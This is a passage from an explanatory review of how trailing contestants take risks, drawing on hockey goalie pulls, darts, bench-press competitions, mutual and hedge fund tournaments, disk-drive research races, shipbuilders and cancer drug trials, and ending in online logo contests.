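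Other researchers agree that coaches wait too long but differ on the best moment. Beaudoin and Swartz, in *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, simulated matches that included penalties and home advantage, and found strategies that coaches did not appear to use. In The Peak's *Trailing NHL teams should pull goalies earlier* (2014), Swartz recommends pulling the goalie with three minutes left when a team is one goal behind. *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play* adds the puck's starting position to Asness and Brown's model, since a team close to the opponent's goal risks less by leaving its net empty.

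A calculation shows why three minutes and six minutes before the end can both be reasonable times to pull the goalkeeper. It assumes that a team is one goal behind with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and that each side scores in 0.65% of ten-second spells while both goalkeepers are playing. Once the trailing team's net is empty, it uses Asness and Brown's rates of 1.97% for that team and 4.30% for its opponent.

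| Goalkeeper removed with | Chance of equalising before conceding another goal |
|---|---|
| 6:10 left | 28.6% |
| 4:50 left | 28.9% |
| 3:00 left | 27.9% |
| 1:00 left | 23.4% |
| Never | 19.2% |

The calculation ignores the chance of recovering after conceding again, so it slightly undervalues early removal. Choosing three minutes instead of six makes a difference of less than 1 percentage point, but waiting until the last minute loses about 5 points. Trailing teams were therefore right to take the gamble, but they gave up much of its value by waiting. This fits the earlier explanation that coaches fear looking foolish.

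Coaches have changed their behaviour since. In April 2014, the Colorado Avalanche's coach, Patrick Roy, removed his goalkeeper with three minutes left and his team 3–2 down, and the team equalised and won in overtime. In The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier*, his successor, Jared Bednar, credits Roy with being one of the first to remove the goalkeeper early, with a "nothing to lose" attitude. The former coach Paul MacLean wrote for the league's website that the move usually fails but is still worth making.

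MacLean also stresses that teams must practise playing with the extra attacker. At the 1980 Olympics, the Soviet team trailed the United States 4–3 with ten minutes left and never removed its goalkeeper. Asness and Brown quote a Soviet defender, who said that the coach did not believe in the tactic and that the team had never tried it, even in practice. A team that does not prepare a gamble while it is winning may therefore be unable to use it when it falls behind.

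Genakos and Pagliero cite a 2005 soccer study by Grund and Gürtler, which found that losing teams were more likely to make a risky substitution. This supports the hockey finding that trailing teams take more risk, but it does not show whether they do so at the right time.

### Trailing without a visible gamble

In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) studied 4,776 professional darts contests among more than 400 players from 2010 to 2020. The draw pairs stronger players with randomly chosen weaker ones, so the skill gap depends partly on chance. As the gap widened, the weaker player scored worse and the stronger one somewhat better. Favourites therefore won more often than the difference in skill alone would suggest.

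The underdogs' lower scores look like discouragement, as Brox and Goller interpret them. But the study measures performance, not the risk that players chose, and an underdog who aimed at harder targets in the hope of an exceptional score would also do worse on average. Such risk-taking should make scores vary more, which discouragement need not do. When the underdog had a head start, which in darts comes from throwing first, that player scored better and the favourite scored no worse. Narrowing the gap can thus help a trailing player perform better without giving anyone a reason to take more risk.

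Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, also study announced weights, but in amateur bench-press competitions, which offer no prize money. Their data include more than 175,000 participants in the largest equipment category alone. Lifters attempted heavier weights when a rival above them was within reach, and their success rate fell when they tried to overtake. They also chose heavier weights when a rival below threatened to pass them, but in that case they succeeded slightly more often.

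The reaction to a threat from below seems to contradict the prediction that a contestant who is ahead plays safe. Part of the explanation may be that a light lift is not safe when a rival is about to overtake. A lifter who stays on the current score will then lose the place, and so is almost in a laggard's position already. However, Genakos and Pagliero's elite lifters became more cautious when the rival below was close and the rival above was far away, so the two studies do not fully agree.

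Nishihata and Otani also simulated competitions without pressure from rivals. Many lifters chose lighter weights and succeeded less often in these simulations, but others did better. Some lifters therefore seem to respond to their rivals in a way that harms their own results, which is a different mistake from the hockey coaches' delay. Nishihata and Otani cite large studies of basketball, football and rugby that contradict the idea that being slightly behind makes a team more likely to win.

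### Known odds and a fixed end

In a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum, Genakos compares the athletes he studied with a drug company that falls behind in a patent race and explores riskier projects. The incentives may be similar, but a weightlifter knows from years of training roughly how likely they are to lift a given weight, while the company has to guess its chances.

A hockey match also ends at a fixed time, so a coach can work backwards from the final whistle to decide when a trailing team should start taking more risks. A research race may end whenever a rival makes the discovery, or continue for years in a new form, so a trailing firm can't calculate the last sensible moment to gamble.

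Chicago Booth Review's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* reports Asness and Brown's point that investment chiefs, unlike coaches, cannot play game after game under the same conditions, starting from zero each time. Hockey coaches had that opportunity and still waited too long to pull their goalies. A firm that faces a large gap only once or twice has even less chance to learn how much risk to take. It may stay too long with a method that cannot catch the leader, or abandon one that only needed more time.

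A failed lift or an empty net also harms nobody outside the contest, and a chicken grower's bad flock costs only the grower and the company. A drug company's failed gamble, however, may injure patients who had no say in the decision. Athletes who gamble when they are behind never have to weigh that kind of harm, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what contestants would do if outsiders could be hurt.

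## Fund managers who trail at mid-year

Mutual funds pool investors' savings and pay a manager to invest them. The contest between funds restarts every January, and anyone can calculate from published prices a fund's rank and how much its value swings. Since the 1990s, economists have used these prices to test the tournament hypothesis, which holds that funds trailing at mid-year raise their risk in the second half more than leading funds do. They usually measure risk by volatility, the standard deviation of a fund's returns.

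### Why a fund's year resembles a tournament

In strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, the economists Keith Brown and Laura Starks put the usual management fee at 0.25% to 0.60% of a fund's assets, so a fund company earns more when investors add money. Investors choose funds mainly by past results, so successful funds attract most of the new money, while poor ones stay about the same size. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the top 5% of funds in each category grew by nearly 12% from new money over the following year, and that inflows rose most steeply within the top 20%.

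The manager's own pay can follow the same pattern. Brown and Starks describe a typical contract with a bonus equal to the base salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, half the salary for the next quarter, and no bonus below the median. A manager just below the median therefore earns the same as one in last place. Such a manager gains from a large rise and loses nothing more from a large fall, like the holder of an option to buy a share.

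Suppose a fund must finish the year at least 3 percentage points above the median to reach the top quarter. A manager on course to finish 4 points below the median, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has an expected bonus of 10% of salary. Doubling the standard deviation without changing the average raises the expected bonus to 25%. For a manager on course to finish 4 points above the median, the same change lowers it from 72% to 62%.

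The flow of new money gives even managers who are not behind an incentive to gamble. Half the managers earn a bonus under this contract, but the largest inflows go to about a fifth of funds. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler showed that when fewer than half the contestants win, a contestant in the middle of the field also benefits from a wider spread of possible results.

### The first test

In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented American funds from 1976 to 1991. They treated each calendar year as a separate tournament and divided each fund's volatility after mid-year by its volatility before. A fund whose monthly returns had a standard deviation of 4% in the first half and 5% in the second would have a ratio of 1.25.

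They then sorted the funds into four groups by whether their mid-year return and their ratio were each above or below the median. If past performance had no effect on risk, each group would hold about a quarter of the funds. The tournament hypothesis predicts more than that in two groups, trailing funds with high ratios and leading funds with low ones, and Brown and colleagues found this pattern. It grew stronger as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance. According to Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, the pattern was present only from 1986 to 1991, not in the first half of the 1980s.

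This test shows which funds changed their risk more often than others, but not by how much. The ratios are also relative, so if every fund cut its risk in the second half and the leaders cut theirs most, the table would look the same as if trailing managers had taken more risk. The result could therefore come from trailing managers taking more risk, leaders protecting their position, or both.

### Daily returns instead of monthly ones

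A standard deviation estimated from the six monthly returns in half a year is typically wrong by about 30%, compared with about 6% when it is estimated from some 125 daily returns. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns, and the tournament pattern disappeared. Jans and Otten report that Busse's sample covered 230 American funds from 1985 to 1995, and that funds above the median raised their risk more than those below it.

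Busse attributes the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. Some shares trade so rarely that their prices take several days to reflect news. If a fifth of each day's return carries over to the next, monthly returns vary about 21% more than they would if the days were independent, even though daily returns vary by the same amount. A change in autocorrelation between the two halves of the year can look like a change in risk even if the manager has done nothing.

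The daily test has critics too. Jans and Otten cite work by Goriaev, Nijman and Werker, who found that the monthly test is more robust to autocorrelation than the daily one. Funds with similar holdings also rise and fall together. If a hundred funds own the same kind of company, a change in those companies' volatility affects all hundred, and a test that treats the funds as independent will exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

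### The sorting bias

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found a problem with how researchers divide funds into winners and losers. Ranking funds by mid-year return also sorts them by how much risk they took in the first half. Funds that were unusually volatile in that period tend to become calmer later, and unusually calm funds tend to become more volatile. This reversion to the mean can happen without any manager deciding to change a fund's risk.

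Suppose 100 funds all have a normal volatility of 5%. In the first half of the year, chance raises volatility to 6% for 50 of them and lowers it to 4% for the rest. The stock market rises, which helps the riskier funds, so 35 of the 50 more volatile funds rank in the upper half at mid-year. In the second half, every fund's volatility returns to 5%.

| Position at mid-year | Volatility falls (ratio 0.83) | Volatility rises (ratio 1.25) |
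|---|---|---|
| Leading | 35 funds | 15 funds |
| Trailing | 15 funds | 35 funds |

Seventy per cent of the trailing funds seem to have raised their risk, against 30% of the leading ones, though no manager changed anything. If shares had fallen instead, the volatile funds would have trailed, and more of the leading funds would seem to have raised their risk. The bias can therefore create the appearance of a tournament in some years and of its opposite in others, which is how Schwarz explains the mixed results of earlier studies. Karoui and Meier (2015) point out in *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* that his objection applies to regressions as well as to tables of counts.

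After correcting for the bias that undermines the earlier tests, Schwarz still found that managers who trailed in the first half of the year raised their risk in the second, whether or not the market had risen. The correction makes this the best support for the hypothesis from mutual funds.

Cullen, Gasbarro and colleagues (2009), in *Mutual Fund Risk*, reached a different conclusion by looking at trades instead of returns. From the quarterly shareholdings of 3,142 funds between 1991 and 2006, they calculated how much each share contributed to its fund's risk. They classed an increase in risk as deliberate if the manager had mostly bought the shares that added most risk and sold those that added least. Among funds that changed their risk deliberately, they found no reversion to the mean and no evidence that past returns had driven the change. Any link between trailing and deliberate changes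 in total volatility was weak and in the direction of less risk.

The two findings do not quite contradict each other. Schwarz's abstract describes a change in risk over the second half of the year, while Cullen and colleagues followed funds from quarter to quarter, and a manager concerned with the December ranking might behave differently in March than in the second half. Cullen and colleagues' strict test of intention would also miss a manager who added risk through a few large positions but traded everything else as usual.

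### Leaders who gamble

The tournament hypothesis treats the leader's behaviour as given. In Taylor's 2003 model, which Jans and Otten summarise, two managers anticipate each other's moves. The leader is more likely than the laggard to take risks because the two funds can buy the same assets, so their gambles can succeed or fail together.

Suppose one fund is 5 points ahead at mid-year, and each manager must choose between holding shares or cash until December. Shares beat cash by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12. If both managers make the same choice, the gap stays fixed and the leader wins. If the leader holds shares and the laggard holds cash, the leader wins 77% of the time. If the leader holds cash and the laggard holds shares, the leader wins 53% of the time. This is the same guessing game as in Cabral's example of the two ceramics, and in equilibrium the leader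 holds shares about 67% of the time and the laggard about 33%.

Jans and Otten applied Brown and colleagues' test to a sample that grew from 142 British funds in 1989 to 422 in 2003, trying five different months as the cut-off between the two parts of the year. They found no consistent effect over the whole period. From 1989 to 1996, trailing funds raised their risk more than leading funds at four of the five cut-offs, but from 1997 to 2003 leading funds raised theirs more at four of the five. Jans and Otten suggest that managers changed their behaviour after Brown and colleagues published their paper in 1996, because leaders now expected trailing managers to gamble and raised their own risk in response.

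The sorting bias could also explain this result. Share prices fell for three years in a row after 1999, and in a falling market the volatile funds trail and then become less volatile, which makes the leaders appear to be the ones taking more risk. Jans and Otten wrote before Schwarz's paper and did not correct for this bias, so their data are consistent with either explanation.

Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, also predict that mid-year winners hold the more volatile portfolio, but in their model managers do not have to guess what rivals will do. There are a very large number of managers, each too small to affect the others. Each can hold shares or a safe bond but cannot bet on falling prices. The further a fund finishes above the industry average, the more new money it attracts, and this reward rises ever more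 steeply. A manager therefore wants the fund to differ from the average as much as possible, in either direction, and puts everything into one asset.

Suppose the average fund is worth 100 at mid-year and has 50 of it in shares. A leading fund worth 110 can hold 110 in shares, which is 60 more than the average fund, or none, which is 50 less. Shares make it differ more, so it buys them. A trailing fund worth 90 would differ by only 40 with shares and by 50 with bonds, so it chooses bonds. In general, a manager buys shares when the fund's value is at least twice the average fund's holding of shares.

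Both managers in this example are gambling, although only the leader holds a volatile portfolio. The trailing manager is betting that shares will fall while rivals own them. A researcher who looked only at volatility would conclude that the trailing manager was cautious and the leader reckless. The better measure is tracking error, the variability of the difference between a fund's return and the market's or its rivals' returns. According to Cullen and colleagues, Chen and Pennacchi found that managers of poorly performing funds tend to increase tracking error but not total volatility.

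Basak and Makarov argue that Busse's evidence does not refute tournament behaviour, since a tournament in their model produces exactly what he found. This argument makes the general claim that funds compete for rank harder to test, because gambling by either trailing or leading funds would support it. Their prediction also weakens when managers dislike risk. If managers are cautious enough, their portfolios hardly depend on mid-year performance, and if they can also bet on falling prices, volatility can even decrease as that performance improves.

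### A lead worth protecting

In the model in Chen, Hughson and Stoughton's paper (final version September 2025), three or more funds compete for one prize. All of them take as much risk as they can in the first period, and all the trailing funds still do in the second. The leader plays safe only if its lead is large enough.

A leader with several rivals may do better by gambling when its lead is small, because it must beat the best of them and one is likely to be lucky. Suppose a leader faces two laggards who are level with each other, and each fund can either play safe, with no further variation in its return, or gamble, with a standard deviation of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the leader wins 38% of the time by playing safe and 42% by gambling. With a lead of 1, it wins 71% of the time by playing safe and 63% by gambling. Against a single rival, playing safe would be better in both cases.

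Chen and colleagues tested the model on American share funds from 1999 to 2022, and the 2024 version reports 58,419 yearly records with daily returns. They compared each fund's volatility before and after the end of June, ranking funds only against others of the same type. In a typical year, annual volatility in the middle three-fifths fell by about 2 percentage points. The top fifth cut theirs by 0.42 points more than that, and the bottom fifth by 0.34 points more. Relative to the first half, trailing funds therefore took more risk than leading ones, but only because they cut volatility by 0.08 points less, when average volatility was 20%.

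Leading funds cut volatility by about 0.63 points more for each extra percentage point of lead. The median leading fund was 1.5 points above the threshold for the top fifth, and only one in twenty was more than 3.35 points above it. Chen and colleagues found that almost all of the reduction came from the top tenth of funds, especially the top twentieth, which cut volatility by about 1.9 points from July and 2.3 from December. Funds between the 80th and 90th percentiles behaved much like the middle group.

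Some of this may be reversion to the mean. Volatile funds tend to finish near the top or bottom of the ranking because their results vary more. If half the funds have returns that vary twice as much as the rest, about 70% of the funds in both the top fifth and the bottom fifth are volatile ones, against 37% in the middle. When volatility later returns to normal, funds at both ends will seem to reduce risk, and those furthest out will reduce it most. The regression that Chen and colleagues describe does not hold first-half volatility constant. They reply that reversion alone should affect both ends equally, whereas the size of the lead mattered much more for leaders than the size of the deficit did for laggards. That difference suggests that leaders deliberately reduce risk to some extent, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

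### Fear of dismissal

The comparison with an option leaves out the possibility that the manager will lose the job. Brown and Starks mention in passing that this could happen if a gamble went badly wrong. The table below covers the same manager with the typical bonus contract, but adds dismissal for finishing more than 10 points below the median.

| Expected finish relative to the median | Standard deviation | Expected bonus (share of salary) | Chance of dismissal |
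|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points above | 4 | 72% | under 0.1% |
| 4 points above | 8 | 62% | 4% |
| 4 points below | 4 | 10% | 7% |
| 4 points below | 8 | 25% | 23% |
| 12 points below | 4 | 0.1% | 69% |
| 12 points below | 8 | 5% | 60% |

The manager who is 4 points behind gains 15% of a year's salary by gambling but is 16 percentage points more likely to be dismissed. If losing the job costs more than about a year's salary, the manager should play safe. The manager who is 12 points behind will probably lose the job anyway, and gambling both lowers that risk and raises the bonus. Fear of dismissal can therefore discourage gambling by managers who are moderately behind and encourage it by those who are far behind.

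Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele examined this conflict in 2009. According to *Mutual fund tournaments*, a literature review by Boumda, Duxbury and colleagues, the 2009 study suggests that managers who trail at mid-year cut their risk relative to leading managers when their jobs are in danger, and raise it when their jobs are safe because pay then matters more to them. The prize is the same in both cases, so the reversal comes from the consequences of a heavy defeat.

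*Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences*, a study of British funds, finds something similar among managers who work for the same company and compete for its support. In falling markets, mid-year winners raised their risk more than losers did, which the study attributes to losers' worries about their jobs. But reversion to the mean could produce the same pattern in a falling market, and Schwarz's corrected results did not depend on market conditions in the first half of the year. The evidence that pay and job security have opposite effects on risk-taking is plausible, but the evidence that the market determines which effect is stronger is less secure.

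Managers may also care about rank for its own sake, as the earlier experiments with finance professionals suggest. Qiu's 2003 study, which Boumda and colleagues also review, found that managers close to the top were more likely to gamble, while fear of dismissal reduced risk-taking. Weightlifters just outside the medals were also more likely to gamble.

### Hedge funds

Hedge funds are private funds for wealthy investors and institutions. Their managers have more freedom to borrow and to bet on falling prices. A manager usually earns a percentage of the assets, plus an extra fee when returns exceed a benchmark. Most contracts also include a high-water mark, which means the manager cannot collect the extra fee until the fund has recovered its past losses.

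Earlier studies disagreed about how these managers respond to trailing. Brown, Goetzmann and Park found in 2001 that leading funds cut their risk and trailing funds hardly changed theirs, while Aragon and Nanda found in 2012 that poor performers took more risk. Both studies relied on data that funds chose to report to commercial databases. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Andrews and Gadgil, 2024), a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, instead uses confidential reports that large funds must file with the regulator. Its sample contains 10,274 yearly records from 2013 to 2022, and the median fund held about $1.1 billion.

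In the second half of the year, funds in the bottom fifth at mid-year raised the standard deviation of their monthly returns by 0.4 percentage points more than funds in the middle of the ranking, and the top fifth raised theirs by 0.2 points more. The average standard deviation was 4%. Andrews and Gadgil suggest that the worst performers gamble to avoid dismissal, while the best feel secure enough to pursue a larger fee. Funds below their high-water mark also raised volatility by about 0.1 points more than other funds.

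These estimates allow for reversion to the mean. When one fund's volatility was 1 point higher than another's in the first half of the year, nearly half of that difference disappeared in the second. This reversion is bigger than any effect of rank, so a study that did not adjust for it could easily find the opposite result. It may be one reason why funds at both the top and bottom of the ranking raise their risk here and reduce it in Chen and colleagues' data, though the funds also differ.

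The effect varied widely between years. In 2022 the bottom fifth raised volatility by 1.5 points more than the middle, nearly three times the next largest yearly difference. The difference was almost zero in 2021 and slightly negative in 2015. It was positive in nine of the ten years, which partly supports Andrews and Gadgil's claim that no single period drives their results, but 2022 accounts for much of the average. Among funds that invest mainly in shares, which most resemble mutual funds, the bottom fifth raised volatility by only 0.12 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

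Hedge fund investors leave after poor results, so the manager's position is less like an option than a mutual fund manager's. The prospect of withdrawals seems to make trailing managers gamble more. Managers in the bottom fifth whose investors could withdraw all their money within a month raised volatility by 0.2 points more than those whose investors could withdraw nothing in that time. Funds that borrowed responded less to trailing, perhaps because lenders watch them or limit what they can do.

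Trailing managers increased their borrowing and other exposures by about 10% of the fund's value relative to their peers. They also traded less often, which may mean they bought assets that are harder to sell. Their returns moved more closely with those of the hedge fund industry, while the leading funds' returns moved less closely with them. Cabral's model predicts the reverse. Trailing hedge funds seem to have made the same bets as the rest of the industry, but larger, which helps them catch the leaders only if the leaders hold smaller positions in those bets.

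A market crash pushes many funds below their high-water marks at once. Andrews and Gadgil warn that the managers may then take more risk at the same time and make the turmoil worse. This is a form of shared disaster risk, since lenders and other investors could lose money too.

### What the extra risk buys

The changes in volatility are small compared with what the models predict. In Chen and colleagues' model, every trailing fund takes the maximum risk available. A hedge fund that raises its monthly standard deviation from 4% to 4.4% in July raises the standard deviation of its second-half return from about 9.8% to 10.8%. If it needs 8 points to reach its target, its chance rises from 21% to 23%. Some managers may increase risk much more than this, since an average over a fifth of all funds can hide a few extreme decisions, but most evidently don't take the maximum risk.

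Some studies find no benefit from the extra risk. Boumda and colleagues cite work by Huang and others showing that funds that increase their risk often perform worse afterwards. They found that managers who improved on their mid-year rank attracted more new money, but that changes in risk were not directly linked to these inflows. Jans and Otten found that trailing funds closed some of the gap in the years when they took more risk, so the cost to investors varies by period.

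The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on method. Studies of mutual funds have reached different results using monthly returns, daily returns and trading records, and adjusting for first-half risk can change the result again. The most defensible reading is that trailing managers whose jobs are not in immediate danger take slightly more risk than leading ones, and that part of the difference comes from leaders becoming cautious.

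A fund manager can act on the incentive much faster than the head of a research laboratory. Futures contracts, which commit the buyer to a later purchase at a price fixed now, let a manager add market risk for a small deposit. The average hedge fund in Andrews and Gadgil's sample could sell 74% of its holdings within 30 days without moving the price. The manager can also estimate the risk from past prices and reverse the position a week later. A laboratory that wants a riskier project has to find an idea, hire people who understand it and wait, perhaps for years, to learn whether it works. Liu's model, in which a firm switches freely between a safe and a risky method, therefore fits a fund better than a laboratory.

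Laboratories do not necessarily gamble less than funds do. A fund that owns dozens of shares can seldom gain 50 points on its rivals in six months, however bold its manager, but one discovery can move a laboratory from far behind into the lead. A laboratory's risks are also harder to see. Investors and employers can check a fund's volatility every day, but may not learn for years that a research director has bet on an unlikely idea.

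## Firms' research choices and innovation contests

The race models describe rival research firms, but few studies observe how uncertain a method each firm picks, which is the central decision in those models. Most researchers instead use the data that are available, which are companies' published research spending and the new products listed in the trade press. Neither measures variance-seeking. For example, a trailing firm's spending rises if it puts more effort into the standard method, but stays the same if it moves its existing budget to an idea that is unlikely to work.

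### Disk drives and mainframe computers

Makers of hard disk drives compete on how much data they can store in a given area of disk, so researchers can tell who leads in any year. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, after accounting for technological opportunity, limits on financing and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or faced many entrants, and such firms have less reason to react to any one rival.

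Laggards in the disk drive industry innovated more often than leaders, but that does not mean they chose riskier methods. Lerner links his result to the economist Jennifer Reinganum's explanation, which does not depend on how much research results vary. Suppose the leader earns 6 from its current drive, a laggard earns 1, and whoever develops a better drive will earn 10. The leader would gain 4 from developing it, because the new drive would replace its own sales, and the laggard would gain 9. If development costs 5, only the laggard will pay for it, even if success is certain.

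Igami (2013) used data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to study why established firms innovated later than entrants, even though they had lower costs and good reason to move first. Igami estimated that their reluctance to replace their own products explains at least 51% of the delay. Entrants' taste for risk could explain at most part of the rest.

In *Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues (2004) followed the industry from 1965 to 1998. Like Lerner, they found that each year's technology leaders were less likely to innovate the following year than the firms right behind them. The timing of product launches could explain some of this. If each firm brings out a new drive every two years, this year's leader has probably just launched one, and its rivals are due to launch next.

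They also found that firms well behind the leaders survived longer than a winner-take-all race would suggest. Explanations based on the firms' market strategies did not account for this, but the data fitted a process in which each firm's technology grows by a random percentage. For example, if every firm's storage density rises by either 10% or 50% a year, with equal chances, firms that all start at 100 could be anywhere from 161 to 759 after five years. They would differ this much even though they all used the same method, so a wide spread of outcomes is poor evidence that some firms gambled.

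*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* comes closer to addressing the choice of method. Its model, tested on disk drives from 1977 to 1997, predicts that small firms sell their own innovations when they pioneer a new product generation but license them when the generation is mature. Leadership in mature generations tends to last, so a small firm's best opening is a change of generation. Similarly, a laggard in Andrews's model turns to an unusual technology because catching up on the standard one costs too much. The disk-drive study does not show whether the new generation was also the riskier bet.

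However, Khanna and Iansiti (1997), in *Firm Asymmetries and Sequential R&D*, collected data at every manufacturer of mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments use for their central records. They found that firms with larger market shares set more aggressive targets for the stages of development, as did firms with more resources. If harder targets are riskier, this contradicts the prediction that trailing firms take risks and leaders play safe. But a firm with many engineers may reach a hard target as reliably as a poorer firm reaches an easy one, so the leaders' projects may not have been riskier.

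In an earlier history of the mainframe industry, *Technological Evolution, System Architecture and the Obsolescence of Firm Capabilities*, Iansiti and Khanna (1995) found that customers saw steady improvement in the finished machines while the components inside changed abruptly. New technical concepts often made firms' existing skills obsolete. A researcher who tracked only the performance of the whole computer would have missed the points at which firms had to choose between a familiar component and an untried one.

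### Firms that miss their own targets

Management researchers usually study a firm's performance relative to its aspiration level, not its distance from a leader. Greve (2003), in *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, used data from shipbuilding firms to study how much a firm spends on research and whether it then launches what its researchers have developed. Greve predicted that poor results would increase both research spending and the likelihood of a launch, and that spare resources would also increase spending by letting managers experiment. Greve found that high performance reduced both research intensity and launches, and that spare resources raised research intensity.

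Later writers have described this result differently. Gentry (2012), in *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts and analyst coverage*, lists it among studies showing that firms raise research intensity when performance falls below target and lower it when performance exceeds the target. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, cite it as finding no effect on risk-taking below the target. The two descriptions are compatible if research intensity falls as a firm rises above its target but stays flat below it. A firm below its target would then spend more on research than a very successful one, but no more if it fell far short than if it just missed. On that reading, the shipbuilders are better evidence that success makes firms cautious than that failure leads them to take risks.

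Research intensity, usually defined as research spending divided by sales, can be a misleading measure of how firms respond to failure. If a firm keeps spending 5 on research while its sales fall from 100 to 80, its intensity rises from 5% to 6.25%, and it seems to have responded by searching harder.

Audia and Greve looked at the expansion of shipyards, a more plainly risky decision. Demand for ships swings widely, and a yard cannot easily dispose of specialised equipment it no longer needs. They studied 11 Japanese shipbuilders listed on the stock market between 1974 and 1995. In their theory, managers watch two levels of performance, the target and the survival point, below which the firm fails. A large firm can endure several bad years, so its managers concentrate on the target and take risks to reach it. A small firm is closer to failure, so its managers concentrate on surviving.

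The results broadly fit this theory. In one of Audia and Greve's estimates, if return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' stake) fell 10 percentage points below a firm's usual level, the smallest firm, with 538 employees, would have about 7% less machinery than otherwise. The largest, with 78,104 employees, would have about 31% more. The effect changes from a decrease to an increase at about 1,600 employees in that estimate and at up to 6,600 in others. When they used return on assets to explain overall expansion, small firms still became more cautious, but large ones did not clearly respond.

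The small shipbuilders illustrate the condition, set out at the start, that a heavy defeat must not be much worse than a narrow one. They also resemble fund managers who fear dismissal. However, the race models imply that the distance from rivals should matter most, and the study found that firms reacted to falling below their own past performance, while falling below the average of other shipbuilders had no clear effect. Audia and Greve suggest that managers thought their yards too different from others to compare.

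Evidence from a wider set of industries suggests that weaker firms cut back on research. Chen and Ming (2022), in *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion*, examined American manufacturers from 1970 to 2010 in years when their industry's profits fell sharply. The firms with the lowest research intensity in their industry reduced it further, while those with the highest raised it. In Chen and Ming's model, a small loss of profit makes both leader and laggard work harder to recover it, and a very large loss discourages both. A moderate loss encourages the leader, whose research costs less, but discourages the laggard. They also cite a 2009 study by Philippe Aghion and others, which found that competition from foreign entrants made firms near the technological frontier innovate more and firms far from it innovate less.

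These results fit the models in which a laggard slows down or drops out. They are weak evidence about how risky a laggard's remaining research is, since a firm can halve its budget and spend the rest on one long shot.

### Drug companies with one candidate

Drug trials give a clearer view of individual projects, because companies must test each candidate in stages and the results are often public. Phase I trials mainly check safety in small groups. Phase II trials test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials repeat the test on up to several thousand patients. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with early-stage ones, defined as having revenue of no more than $30 million, and divided the early-stage firms by whether they held at least $30 million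 in cash.

| Sponsor | Drugs in Phase I | Entered Phase II within two years | Of those, entered Phase III within three years | Share of all starting drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) | 15.8% |
| Early-stage, little cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 12.7% |
| Early-stage, ample cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) | 2.4% |

Early-stage firms moved more of their drugs into Phase II than mature firms did. Tumours shrank in about 6% of the early-stage firms' Phase II patients, compared with 12% in the mature firms' trials.

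Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this to managers who do not want to close their only project. Suppose a Phase II trial costs $23.5 million, the average in an earlier study of large companies. If success is worth $200 million and an abandoned drug is worth nothing, the trial benefits shareholders only when its chance of success is at least 12%. Managers who value keeping the project going at $10 million would run the trial even if the chance were as low as 7%. A manager at a large company can move on to another drug, so has less reason to continue a weak one.

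The results so far would look similar if early-stage firms were gambling on a larger prize, and Guedj and Scharfstein tested for that. They measured a drug's novelty by counting how many drugs with the same mechanism had entered trials before it. Early-stage firms' drugs were on average the 22nd of their kind and mature firms' the 25th, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Early-stage firms accepted worse odds, but their successful drugs did not earn more. The seven they brought to market sold an average of $108 million in their third year, compared with $204 million for mature firms' drugs.

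That makes the case awkward for the theory. If the prize is fixed, a project with a 10% chance of success has both a lower average return and a narrower spread than one with a 50% chance, with a standard deviation of 30% of the prize instead of 50%. Going ahead is riskier than stopping, but the firms were keeping a poor method, not choosing one because its results vary widely. Guedj and Scharfstein also did not measure the gap between rivals. Their early-stage firms trail only in the sense that they have not yet sold a drug.

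The role of cash is also ambiguous. Firms close to bankruptcy have the least to lose and so should be the most willing to gamble, but firms with ample cash were the most likely to push ahead. Poorer firms may have wanted to do the same but been unable to raise the money, as Guedj and Scharfstein's model predicts.

Early-stage firms may also have started with worse drugs than mature firms. If they had applied a lower standard to similar candidates, at least as large a share of their starting drugs should have reached Phase III. Only 8% did, about half the mature firms' rate. A shortage of money explains some of this, since an average Phase III trial cost $86 million and the median early-stage firm held $35 million in cash. It does not explain why the firms with more cash did worst or why fewer of their patients responded. Patricia Danzon and two colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern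 among small firms and attributed it to inexperience in running trials.

### Online contests

Researchers can see more of how competitors work in online contests, because the platform stores every entry and its rating. In *Creativity Under Fire* (2020), Daniel Gross studied commercial logo competitions, in which a client offers a prize and rates designs as they arrive. He measured originality by comparing the content of the images. As competition intensified, designers moved from adjusting their earlier work to submitting original, untested ideas, but under heavy competition they stopped putting effort into the contest.

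All three responses appear in a small example. Suppose a designer has an entry of quality 10 in a $1,000 contest, and the chance of winning equals the entry's quality divided by the total quality of all entries. A refined version would certainly have quality 11. An original design has a 15% chance of quality 20; otherwise it is useless and the old entry stands. Either costs $12 of the designer's time.

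| Total quality of rival entries | Gain from refining | Gain from an original design | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.82 | $11.36 | Refine |
| 10 | $23.81 | $25.00 | Try something original |
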